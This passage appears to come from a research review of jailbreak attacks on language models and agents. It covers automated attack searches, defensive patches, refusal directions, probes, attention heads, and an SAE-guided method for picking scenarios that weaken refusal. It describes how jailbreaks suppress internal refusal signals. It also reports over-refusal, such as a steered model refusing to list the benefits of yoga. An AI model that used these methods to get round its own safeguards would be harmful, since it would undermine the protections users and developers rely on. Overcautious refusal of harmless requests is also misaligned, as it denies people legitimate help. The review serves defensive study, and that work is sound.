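| 4 | 6 | 5/8 = 0.63 | Yes |

This is a modest standard. A worthless explanation that the reflector confirms half the time by chance has about a 41% chance of meeting both numerical conditions at some point in its first six tests. The rule can filter out a single lucky success, but it relies on the reflector to identify attacks that worked for some other reason.

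The searches promoted 117 concepts, which together had 574 confirmations and 85 falsifications. The confirmation rate is high partly because the promotion rule selects concepts with good records. The program also recorded 269 ideas that failed their tests. Some came from attacks that the judge counted as successful but that did not work in the way the hypothesis predicted. A library that stored every success would have kept those attacks.

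### Testing the explanations on new tasks

For the held-out tests, Mao and colleagues stopped updating the concepts. For each new task, a model chose one concept and wrote a single attack. These attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average across the 18 settings. Among the other search methods, AutoRISE, which stores an attack program, did best at 32.8%, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores a library of strategies, averaged 30.2%. The benchmarks' own published attacks, each written for a particular task, succeeded 37.0% of the time.

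AutoRISE used the same attacker models as Agent Hacks Agents, so a stronger attacker doesn't explain the gap between them. The other search methods used Qwen 3.7 Max to find their attacks. When Mao and colleagues ran their own search with Qwen against one target model, it tied with the best of these methods on one benchmark, led by 10.7 points on another, and by one task out of 98 on the third.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table averages the held-out results over all 18 settings.

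| Version | Held-out success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 47.0% |
| Promotes concepts after one success | 43.0% |
| Without the critic | 41.2% |
| Without the check on the mechanism | 33.6% |

Removing the check on the mechanism made the largest difference. The program then promoted concepts whenever the judge recorded a success, and the result fell to about the level of AutoRISE. This supports the idea that testing explanations helps an attacker find methods that work on new tasks.

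The critic is a model that reviews the search every ten rounds for problems such as vague hypotheses and attacks that exploit the judge. In one setting, removing it lowered success during the search only slightly, from 74.00% to 72.46%, but lowered held-out success by 17.78 points. A tester who looked only at the search results would have missed that loss. However, this was the largest drop in any setting. Without the critic, held-out success fell in 13 settings, stayed the same in two and rose in three.

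The held-out tests measured only whether an attack worked, and the reflector did not check why. For instance, one concept is that a series of routine edits can remove a required safeguard. In the published held-out example, the model used this concept to write an attack that added a data leak in small steps but removed no safeguard. The attack's success supports the broader idea that an agent can miss harm spread over several steps, but not the specific claim about removing safeguards.

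### Removing the enabling condition

A patch can test an explanation more directly, because if an attack depends on a condition, removing that condition should stop the attack. Mao and colleagues grouped the concepts into eight families and designed a patch for each of the seven that appeared on the AgentHazard benchmark. The patch for false claims of authority requires the system's operator to authorise a privileged action before the agent takes it. The patch for harm split across steps compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with what the task allows.

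The team replayed the same attacks from the same starting state with and without the patches. With all the patches in place, the average success rate fell from 76.11% to 35.00%. A general-purpose guard model lowered it only to 49.4%, and a system prompt telling the agent to refuse harmful requests only to 62.4%. Fixes based on an explanation of the enabling condition can therefore work better than general screening, at least against these attacks.

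The attacks did not adapt to the patches, so a real attacker might do better. Mao and colleagues also don't report how often the patched agents failed at ordinary tasks, and an agent that refused to do anything would have scored 0%. The results would be stronger evidence for the explanations if each patch stopped attacks from its own family but not from the others, because a strict authorisation check might block many harmful actions regardless of how the attacker had persuaded the agent.

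The patch for fictional framing, the family closest to jailbreak scenarios, had relatively little effect. It applied the normal authorisation rules even when the request presented the task as fiction. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 78% on nine attacks against one model, and from 79% to 58% on 19 attacks against another. There were too few attacks to tell whether the patch failed to fully remove the advantage of the fiction or something else in those attacks mattered more.

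### What an agent's actions can't settle

These explanations are claims about the conditions under which an agent behaves in a certain way, and part of the evidence for them is the judgment of a language model, the reflector. On two of the three benchmarks, a program checks whether the harmful action took place, but only the reflector judges whether it happened for the stated reason. The reflector runs on the same model as the component that writes the hypotheses, so both may make the same mistakes. Mao and colleagues don't compare the reflector's judgments with human ones.

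Some of the hypotheses also aren't fully supported by the record of actions. For example, the hypothesis about removing a safeguard is that the agent never works out the combined effect of its edits. The record shows only that the agent made each edit without objecting. It may not have noticed the combined effect, or it may have noticed and continued because each instruction seemed legitimate.

A tester could narrow this down by changing only the last message so that it states the combined effect openly, then checking whether the agent refuses. A refusal would support the explanation, although the agent might also refuse simply because the new sentence sounds alarming. Further black-box tests can rule out alternatives like this one, but the tester is still inferring an internal process from changes in behaviour. Measuring whether the model represented the combined effect while it made the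 original edits requires access to its activations.

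## Tracing a jailbreak's success inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can read the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. They can also change some of those numbers, without changing the prompt, to see whether the answer changes. This can help them find what contributes to a successful jailbreak, which they can't learn from reading the numbers alone because that shows only what accompanies it.

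### Tools for reading and changing activations

A language model processes a prompt in layers, computing an activation (a vector of numbers) for every token at each layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, which passes to the next layer.

The table shows how researchers could use six tools on a model that refuses to discuss umbrellas.

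| Tool | Use in the umbrella example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Record the vectors for a plain question and for the same question in a museum catalogue | Correlation |
| Direction | Measure how far each vector lies along a line that separates umbrella questions from others | Correlation |
| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict from the vectors whether the model will answer | Correlation |
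| Steering | Add a multiple of the umbrella direction to the vectors and see whether refusal returns | Cause |
| Activation patching | Copy vectors from the plain question's run into the catalogue's run | Cause |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Break the vectors into features, such as "umbrella" or "museum" | Correlation, until someone changes a feature |

Steering and patching keep the prompt fixed, so a change in the answer must come from the edit. But a large steering step can push activations outside the range that real prompts produce. Patching reduces this risk because the values it inserts come from a real run, although a mixture of two runs can still be unusual.

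An SAE converts an activation x into a longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = φ(W_e·x + b_e), x̂ = W_d·f + b_d

Training sets the weights W and b, and φ is a function that keeps most features at zero. Each feature has its own direction in W_d, so researchers can steer or patch it like any other direction. The features start without names, so a language model is usually used to describe each feature from the texts on which it is most active.

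### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

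Chat models place fixed template tokens after the user's message to mark where the answer begins. The team calculated r at each of these tokens and at every layer, then used separate instructions to choose the version that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, then r̂·x measures how far activation x lies along the direction. The team tested two edits:

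adding the direction: x′ = x + r

removing the direction: x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 3) for umbrella questions and (1, −1) for other questions. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing the direction changes the activation to (0.8, −0.6), with a reading of 0. Adding r changes it to (5, 5), with a reading of 7.

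When the team removed the direction at every layer and token, the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests they had nearly always refused. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

These edits show that the direction affects refusal, but not how a jailbreak prevents it. To investigate this, Arditi and colleagues studied one attack string on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. When they added the string to a harmful request, the refusal reading fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas it stayed high when they added a random string of the same length. The attack string also caused the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction to shift their attention from the request to the string. The random string controls for the extra text, but the experiment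 covers only one attack string and one model.

Removing the direction doesn't always disable refusal. After the team made the removal permanent in Llama 2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found that they had different directions. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. An SAE analysis attributed this to a core of features shared by all the categories, plus others specific to each. A single direction is therefore more useful for controlling refusal than for describing how it differs between categories.

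Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge they don't know what their direction represents. It separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so it could represent refusal, harm, or danger.

### Registering harm without refusing

Harm and refusal usually occur together, so researchers need cases with only one of them to study them separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so those for a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. By the last template token, they clustered by whether the model refused, and the same request's activations resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered.

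The team took a harm direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the template. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. But adding either one to a harmless request made the model refuse, so the team couldn't show from refusals alone that the directions did different things.

The team therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. They told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical replies.

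| Request | Without steering | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly, after adding it | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No, after subtracting it | No |

The harmful row gives the clearer evidence. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have strengthened "Certainly", but the reply changed to "No". In the harmless row, the reply was already "No", a kind of word the refusal direction makes more likely. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't directly measure whether adding the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged.

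On jailbreak prompts, the refusal reading was low overall, but the harm reading stayed high for some kinds of attack, so it can help detect them. On Qwen2, a classifier based on the harm reading correctly classified 75% of successful persuasion attacks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

Other studies have found the same separation. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks suppress some attention heads but leave others active, and that safety features in the middle layers remain active after an attack succeeds. Chua and colleagues measured the refusal signal during successful persona and PAIR attacks. It rose strongly once the model had begun to answer, but the model kept answering. They conclude that the signal came too late to change the answer.

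### Probes that predict success

If every jailbreak worked by the same internal change, a probe that learned to detect the change in some attacks should also detect it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes on the activation of the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers. Half the examples were successes, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

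When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes predicted jailbreak success with over 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The models had not yet begun to answer, so their activations on the prompt already contained information about the outcome.

That information may have little to do with why an attack works. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on 40%, so a probe could predict success fairly well by recognising which method the attacker used. In the umbrella example, if most successes come from catalogues and most failures from stories, a probe can predict the outcome by detecting a catalogue, without detecting how the catalogue affects the model.

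In a harder test that removes this shortcut, Kirch and colleagues trained on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many individual results were worse than guessing. Transfer was consistently better only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

They then used the probes to edit activations. On 100 plain harmful requests, edits guided by a small neural network increased compliance more than edits along a single direction did, and nearly doubled the original success rate. Edits meant to reduce compliance lowered it more than a round of safety training on the same data did. They allowed only edits that roughly preserved the models' scores on a test of general knowledge.

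The probes had therefore detected something that can influence compliance. But the edits applied to every token of the prompt and answer, and the requests contained no jailbreak, so the experiment doesn't show that any particular jailbreak makes the same internal change.

Poor transfer is evidence against a single explanation of jailbreaks, but it isn't conclusive. A probe can fail on a new method because that method works differently, or because the probe learned something superficial about the old ones. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

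Different attacks could also reach the same last step, a low tendency to refuse, in different ways. A general account of that step would be useful for controlling the model, but it wouldn't explain how a particular prompt led to it. The last step may also differ between attacks, since PAIR's prompts succeeded while the refusal signal was active.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja start from this variety. Their method, LOCA, looks for a small set of internal changes that would have made one successful jailbreak fail. Working one layer at a time, it compares a plain request that the model refused with a jailbreak that got an answer to the same request.

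1. LOCA runs both prompts and records their activations and the model's predictions for the first token of its answer.
2. It matches each token in the jailbreak to one in the plain request. The prompts usually differ in length, so it repeats or skips tokens of the plain request to make them fit. The template tokens are the same in both prompts and match one to one.
3. For every jailbreak token and every SAE feature, it estimates how much closer the two predictions would become if that feature took its value from the plain request.
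4. It makes the single most promising change and leaves the rest of the activation as it was.
5. It recalculates the estimates and repeats steps 3 and 4. In the tests, it made up to 20 changes and recorded when the most likely first token matched the refusal's.

Testing every possible change would take too long, so step 3 uses a linear estimate:

predicted change in D = (slope of D along v) × (v·h_plain − v·h_jailbreak)

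D is the KL divergence between the two predictions, v is the feature's direction, and h is the activation of the matched token in each prompt. The slope measures how fast D changes as the jailbreak's activation moves along v. In a test on Llama, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81, with the largest errors in the early layers.

The invented numbers below show the calculation for one token of a successful catalogue prompt.

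| Feature | Plain question | Catalogue | Change if patched | Slope of D | Predicted change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 1 | +4 | −0.30 | −1.2 |
| Museum | 0 | 4 | −4 | +0.10 | −0.4 |
| Printed form | 1 | 3 | −2 | +0.05 | −0.1 |

LOCA would restore "umbrella" first. If "museum" mattered only because it weakened "umbrella", the slope for "museum" would then drop to about zero, and LOCA would select a different feature. A method that ranked the features only once would still patch "museum", for no benefit.

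Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on successful attacks from Kirch and colleagues' collection. The number of changes needed depended on the model and the layer.

| Model | Layers patched | Average changes before refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | Layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 10 | 12 |

The headline figure of six changes therefore applies to Llama. The sample size is also unclear. The paper's text gives 225 prompt pairs for Llama and 140 for Gemma 3, but the caption to the main results gives 50.

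Two earlier methods, which average the slopes over all tokens and rank the features only once, often failed to restore refusal after 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja had adapted both from other tasks, so the comparison may understate how well the methods perform on those tasks. LOCA also did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed its recalculation, or both the recalculation and the token-specific slopes, which supports their explanation of why it needs fewer changes.

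In Llama's early layers, most of the changes were at the user's words and punctuation. By the middle layers, nearly all of them were at punctuation or template tokens, with a larger share at template tokens than before. This pattern fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal shows up in the template. It also suggests that the model draws on the whole request in early layers and gathers the result near the end of the prompt.

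### How far to trust the named features

In one attack, the prompt told Llama it was in a special developer mode. LOCA restored refusal by changing two features in a middle layer. It strengthened one that is active on harmful requests and weakened one that is active on requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the attack suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming.

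The same attack is much harder to explain from an early layer, where LOCA made five changes. One weakened a feature with no clear pattern, one weakened a feature for text about newsletters and website cookies, and two weakened a feature for full stops in text about chemical companies. The last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. If that description was right, the change should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature.

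A change can therefore restore refusal even when nobody knows what the change means. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, when they searched Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B for features whose removal stops a refusal. Removing the same number of random active features almost never stopped a refusal, so the features they found mattered. But most of those features' descriptions were about programming or punctuation. Three people also used descriptions and examples to judge which kinds of harm some of the features related to, and their majority verdict matched the features' measured activity only 13.4% of the time.

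Prakash and colleagues also found backup features. Of the 110 features that mattered for refusal in Llama, 77 were inactive on prompts where removing them made a difference. They became active only after the team removed other features, and then helped preserve the refusal. Using an SAE to examine an ordinary run would miss them. The features also depend on the SAE, since earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

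Matching tokens at random worked about as well in LOCA as matching them by position. Kumar and Ahuja found this surprising and suggest that most tokens in a refused request may carry similar safety information. If so, a patch may restore a general signal of danger regardless of which word it came from.

LOCA's measure of refusal is also indirect. It counts refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches the first token of the original refusal, but a refusal and a harmful answer can both begin with "I". In 10.0% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs, the two answers began with the same word, so LOCA had little difference between them to measure. Kumar and Ahuja also checked full answers on 50 Llama pairs, and LOCA again did better than the earlier methods. But they made all 20 changes before this check, so it doesn't show that six are enough to prevent a harmful answer.

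### Attention heads that support refusal

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines individual attention heads instead of features. The attack it studies moves a phrase from one part of the prompt to another so that the model treats it as the start of its own answer. The wording stays the same, which makes the two versions easy to compare. On Llama 2 7B, moving the phrase raised the success rate from 0% to between 16% and 58% on three sets of requests.

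The team swapped individual heads' outputs between the two versions to find the heads that most influenced the model's next-token predictions. They then set the output of each of these heads to zero. If attacks succeeded more often, they labelled the head a safety head, and if attacks succeeded less often, a continuation head. The table shows the attack's success rate on one set of requests when they changed three heads at once.

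| Heads changed | Output set to zero | Output multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety heads | 75% | 16% |
| Continuation heads | 44% | 92% |
| Random heads | 58% | Not reported |

The rate was 58% without any changes, so changing the random heads had no effect. Deng and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because the model's tendency to continue text conflicts with its safety training. Wei and colleagues had proposed much the same explanation from prompts alone. The interventions support the idea that these heads have opposite effects. They don't show that training created the conflict, because the team did not vary the training. The labels also come from the same kind of measurement as the results, so the table partly repeats the definition of each group.

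In another, less circular test, the team asked the models whether requests were harmful and told them to answer only "Yes" or "No". With its safety heads set to zero, Llama 2 identified 51.5% of harmful requests, compared with 89.0% normally and 96.2% with the heads at five times their usual strength. In Qwen2.5 7B, setting the safety heads to zero made no difference, and strengthening them lowered the rate from 97.1% to 44.6%.

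Deng and colleagues infer that the heads mainly recognise harm in Llama 2 and mainly produce refusals in Qwen2.5, where strengthening them pushes the model to say "No" whatever the question. Heads with the same label can therefore have different functions in two models of similar size. The team scored both experiments by matching phrases in the first 32 tokens, so they didn't check whether the answers were useful to an attacker.

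### What role play changes

The attack on these heads has no story or persona. Chowdhury and colleagues looked inside four open models during role play, using the wrappers whose parts they had also tested separately. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form. They subtracted the average activation on the harmless requests from the average on the harmful ones, once without role play (r) and once with it (δ), then calculated how much of the original contrast remained:

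remaining contrast = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A value of 1 means the contrast along the original direction is as strong as it was without role play, and 0 means none of it remains. The average values in the later layers of three models were as follows.

| Outcome under role play | At the request | At the tokens just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model stopped refusing | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Model still refused | – | 0.26 to 0.30 |

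The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but the difference was much smaller where the answer began. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern a weakened "safety relay", but don't claim to have found the mechanism that passes the information on. The difference also dropped by about 70% in cases where the model still refused, so a large drop isn't enough to make a model comply.

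As with the refusal rates, the difference in system prompts could explain some of this change. But Gemma 2 had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, with values of 0.80 and 0.11.

To test for a cause, the team edited the models' activations just before the answer. They calculated the average change produced by the scenario part of the wrapper, then reversed it on requests left out of the calculation. This lowered harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models. Reversing the change produced by the suffix lowered it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. These figures are for prompts without a persona, and the effects were less consistent when the prompt included one.

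In Llama 3.1 8B, the team traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one layer. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from the same prompt without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. Replacing random groups of heads didn't have the same effect. For the suffix, the largest effect came from an MLP in an earlier layer, where a similar replacement lowered compliance by 33.3 points.

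Establishing what these parts do was harder. The team suspected that the three heads distinguish between acting out a scenario and analysing it. They copied the heads' outputs from prompts that asked the model to carry out an activity into prompts that asked it to analyse the activity, and harmful compliance fell by 43.8 to 59.4 points. But copying between two wordings of the request for analysis also changed the results, so the heads may respond to the wording. Further tests found no clear pathway from these parts to later ones, so the team could not fully trace how they affect the answer.

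### Restoring refusal and explaining its loss

An edit can restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did. The museum catalogue jailbroke Model 1 and Model 2 equally often, Model 1 because it no longer recognised the topic and Model 2 because recognition no longer led to refusal. Adding a strong enough refusal direction would make both models refuse, so it couldn't show which problem either model had. Restoring only the recognition signal from the plain question could distinguish them, because it should make Model 1 refuse but have little effect on Model 2, where the signal is already strong.

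*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Adding a harm direction to Qwen2.5 1.5B during the attack restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. A monitor that read the same representation without changing it caught every harmful request under attack and raised no false alarms, so the model's activations contained the information needed to tell the requests apart.

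Chowdhury and colleagues found the same side effect when they reversed the scenario's average change, which raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. These edits restore refusals partly by making the model more likely to refuse in general, whether or not the jailbreak had reduced that tendency.

If an internal change causes a jailbreak to succeed, making that change during a prompt without the jailbreak should also raise compliance. LOCA doesn't test this, but Chowdhury and colleagues did, by copying outputs from the three scenario heads into runs without the scenario. Harmful compliance rose by 20.5 points, much less than the 56.2 points it had fallen in the original test. For a group of heads linked to the suffix, it rose by 1.2 points, compared with a fall of 29.5 in the original test. These heads account for part of the effect, but the rest of the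 prompt must change something else as well.

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Safety heads differ even between Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, so researchers can't assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in a larger one. Developers of closed models could run the same tests on their own systems, but outside researchers would need access to the activations.

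## Choosing scenarios by their effect on the model's internal refusal signal

The experiments on role play and other jailbreaks started from prompts that already worked. Peng and colleagues instead start by looking for concepts inside a model that weaken its tendency to refuse, then have a language model write scenarios that activate those concepts. Their method, Concept2Scenario, ranks scenarios by an internal measurement rather than by the number of successful attacks, which let them compare the two ways of choosing scenarios.

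### Adding a scenario's direction to a plain request

Peng and colleagues first tested whether scenarios act on the internal refusal signal at all. They ran 200 harmful requests from HarmBench through Llama 3.1 8B, once alone and once inside a scenario. At layer 27 of the model's 32, they recorded the activation h of the last token in the user's message and averaged the differences:

d_s = (1/200) Σᵢ [ h(T_s(xᵢ)) − h(xᵢ) ]

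They then scaled d_s to a length of 100 and added it to every token of the plain request, without the scenario. They used a probe on the final layer to measure the refusal score, which is higher when the model tends more strongly to refuse.

The test used the 50 requests with refusal scores of at least 8. Their average score was 9.44. Directions taken from a play script and from a police officer's role lowered the average by 11.9 and 11.6 points, respectively. Scenarios that presented the request as code or a table to complete lowered it by 3.2 to 6.2 points, and changing the tense of the question lowered it by about 2.

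The published results list only the 12 scenarios that lowered the score. Peng and colleagues don't say how many scenarios they tested, so the 12 could be nearly all of them or a minority. Two of the 12 barely lowered the score, by 0.04.

They also report no comparison with random directions. This comparison matters because some loss of refusal may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction represents. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B along 1,000 random directions while it processed 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, and it gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time. Steering along 1,000 SAE features produced the same rate.

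That is unlikely to explain the largest drops. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions had much less effect in late layers, and layer 27 is a late layer. The directions for the two scenarios that barely moved the score were also as long as the others, so a step of that size doesn't automatically lower the score.

The experiment measured only a score, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues checked the model's answers on separate requests. Peng and colleagues took their 50 test requests from the 200 used to produce the directions, although each request contributed only half a percent of the average.

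### From concepts to written scenarios

In the first experiment, somebody had to think of the scenarios. Concept2Scenario starts from a long list of concepts instead.

1. Peng and colleagues train an SAE on the target's activations, which gives 65,536 candidate concepts. Only 64 can be active on any one token.
2. They train a probe on 2,800 examples to calculate a refusal score r(x) for any prompt x.
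3. They activate one concept at a time while the model processes a set of prompts, and average the change in the score.
4. They keep the 0.1% of concepts that lower the score most, or about 66.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the passages on which a concept is most active and the words that the concept makes more likely. It then writes a scenario meant to activate the concept, or reports that no usable scenario exists.
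6. They run this text through the target. If the concept is not among the 1,000 most active on average, Gemini sees the measurements and tries again, up to three attempts in all by default.

The average in step 3 is the concept's mean effect:

D_i = (1/N) Σ_x [ r(x with concept i activated) − r(x) ]

Here N is the number of prompts, and a negative D_i means that the concept weakens refusal. The result depends on how strongly the experimenter activates each concept. Typical activation strengths differed across concepts within one model by a factor of 60 to 120, so a single setting would be far too strong for some concepts and barely affect others. Peng and colleagues therefore set each concept to the 25th percentile of its own positive activations on ordinary text, which is a low but natural level.

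To decide where to read the refusal score, they trained probes at several template tokens, on both the chat model and the base model it was made from. They chose the token where the chat model's probe outperformed the base model's by the most, on the theory that safety training had added the most information about refusal there.

Most concepts changed the score by well under 1%. The strongest lowered it by about 30% in Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, but by only about 2% in Qwen3.5 9B. Qwen's top concepts were mostly active on general web text and led to scenarios such as a personal crisis or a software fault. Ministral's were nearly all active on code and led to scenarios that look like structured data. Llama's were active on a mix of web text, code and reference works. These differences might reflect different weaknesses in the models, or the three SAEs might have learned different mixtures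 of concepts. Comparing the top concepts with concepts that don't affect refusal would help distinguish these explanations.

The check in step 6 shows that the text activates the concept, but not that it lowers the refusal score. Short texts also pass it easily. With 64 active concepts per token, a 15-token prompt can activate at most 960 different concepts, so any concept active on even one token would rank in the top 1,000. The check is stricter for longer prompts. Peng and colleagues also run the check with a placeholder in place of the harmful request, and a real request might change which concepts are active.

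### Pairs that do more together

Two concepts may lower the score more together than their separate effects would predict. If D_ij is the mean effect of activating both, the interaction is

I_ij = D_ij − (D_i + D_j)

This is calculated in the same way as the extra effect of combining a story with a long prompt, but with an internal score instead of a success rate. The following example uses invented numbers for a model that refuses to discuss umbrellas.

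| Pair of concepts | D_i | D_j | Sum | Both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, printed form | −2.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Museum, exhibition label | −2.0 | −1.8 | −3.8 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| Timetable, recipe | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −1.8 |

The museum and the printed form reinforce each other and have the largest joint effect. Adding up the separate effects would instead select the museum and the exhibition label, but these concepts largely duplicate each other, so activating both achieves little more than activating one.

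The third pair has the most negative interaction but the smallest joint effect of the three. The interaction is therefore most useful for choosing among concepts that are strong individually. In a case study on Llama, Peng and colleagues examined only pairs from the top 25 scenarios, which reduced the number of possible concept pairs from billions to 300.

For each of the three models, they merged the scenarios in ten pairs that had negative interactions and compatible meanings. They tried the merged scenarios in two attacks, PAIR and Crescendo, and compared them with the stronger scenario of each pair alone, with pairs chosen by the sum of their effects, and with random pairs. On the first query, the interacting pairs' success rate was 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points above that of the best alternative in all six combinations of model and attack. Averaged over the whole query budget, their success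 rate was the highest in five of the six. The exception was PAIR on Qwen, where the single scenarios overtook them after the first query.

The advantage was mostly speed. In the case study, combining two kinds of technical formatting raised PAIR's first-turn success on Llama by 28.0 points over the stronger kind alone, but raised final success by only 2.0 points because both final rates were close to 100%. The same combination succeeded on 36.0% of requests to GPT-5 and 14.0% of those to Claude Haiku 4.5.

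### Compared with scenarios that a language model invents

Peng and colleagues tested the scenarios by adding them to six existing attack methods, including PAIR, Tree of Attacks and X-Teaming. For each request, an attacker model read a library of up to 50 scenarios, picked one to five, and used them to guide its prompts.

Any list of scenarios might help an attacker, so as a control they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for 50 varied jailbreak scenarios without telling it anything about the target's internals, and repeated this three times. The table gives the average success rate of the six original attacks in percent, followed by the change in percentage points with each kind of library. GuidedBench, like HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests.

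| Target and benchmark | Original attacks | Invented by Gemini | Chosen by internal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, GuidedBench | 26.6 | −0.6 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GuidedBench | 74.0 | +12.9 | +18.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GuidedBench | 90.2 | +4.8 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, HarmBench | 24.7 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 78.8 | +10.3 | +14.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B, HarmBench | 94.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |

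The headline gain of 18.2 points comes from Llama on GuidedBench. Scenarios that Gemini made up raised success by 12.9 points in the same setting, so choosing them by their internal effect added about 5 points.

Nearly half of the 18.2 points comes from one attack, DeepInception, which nests one story inside another. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 84.5% with the chosen scenarios and to 81.2% with the invented ones. The original DeepInception uses a fixed template, while both scenario versions have an attacker model write a new story for each request. That change may explain much of the improvement. Without DeepInception, the average gains are 11.5 points for the chosen scenarios and 5.9 for the invented ones.

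Across all 36 combinations of target, benchmark and attack, the original attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time, those with invented scenarios 69.5%, and those with chosen scenarios 72.6%. The chosen scenarios did better than the invented ones in 28 of the 36 combinations, but their average advantage was small, partly because attacks on Ministral already succeeded so often.

The exact size of the advantage is uncertain for two reasons. Peng and colleagues chose each library's size by its success on the same two benchmarks, although size made little difference except on Qwen. They also don't name the judge, and a judge that is more lenient towards answers laid out as code or data, for instance, would favour some libraries over others.

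### Compared with scenarios selected by outcome

The more direct alternative is a search that ranks scenarios by how often they work. Peng and colleagues ranked 512 scenarios by how they performed in attacks on Llama and used the best ones in the same six methods.

| Method of selection | GuidedBench | HarmBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal effect | 92.2% | 93.3% | 60.9 |
| Attack outcomes | 91.3% | 93.7% | 1,060.6 |

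Selecting scenarios by their internal effect achieved nearly the same success as selecting them by measured success rate, with about one-seventeenth of the computing. Computing an internal score takes only one pass through the model for each prompt, while measuring a success rate means running complete attacks with an attacker, a target and a judge.

The result shows that the internal score can replace a lot of trial and error. It doesn't show that the score finds better scenarios, or that an outcome-driven search misses anything important. Even the invented scenarios reached 86.9% and 89.1% on these benchmarks, so neither method could have outperformed the other by much. A comparison on Qwen would be more informative, because most attacks on it still fail.

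The compute ratio also depends on how the outcome-driven search allocates its queries. Testing 512 scenarios took 1,060.6 GPU-hours, or about 2 GPU-hours each. A search that dropped weak scenarios early, as one using the UCB rule does, could use less compute. An outcome-driven search also works on any model that returns text, whereas Concept2Scenario needs the model's weights. To use Concept2Scenario against a closed model, an attacker has to find scenarios on an open one and hope that they transfer.

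### Transfer to closed models

Peng and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all older than the leading models of late 2026. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when they added each library to two of the attacks.

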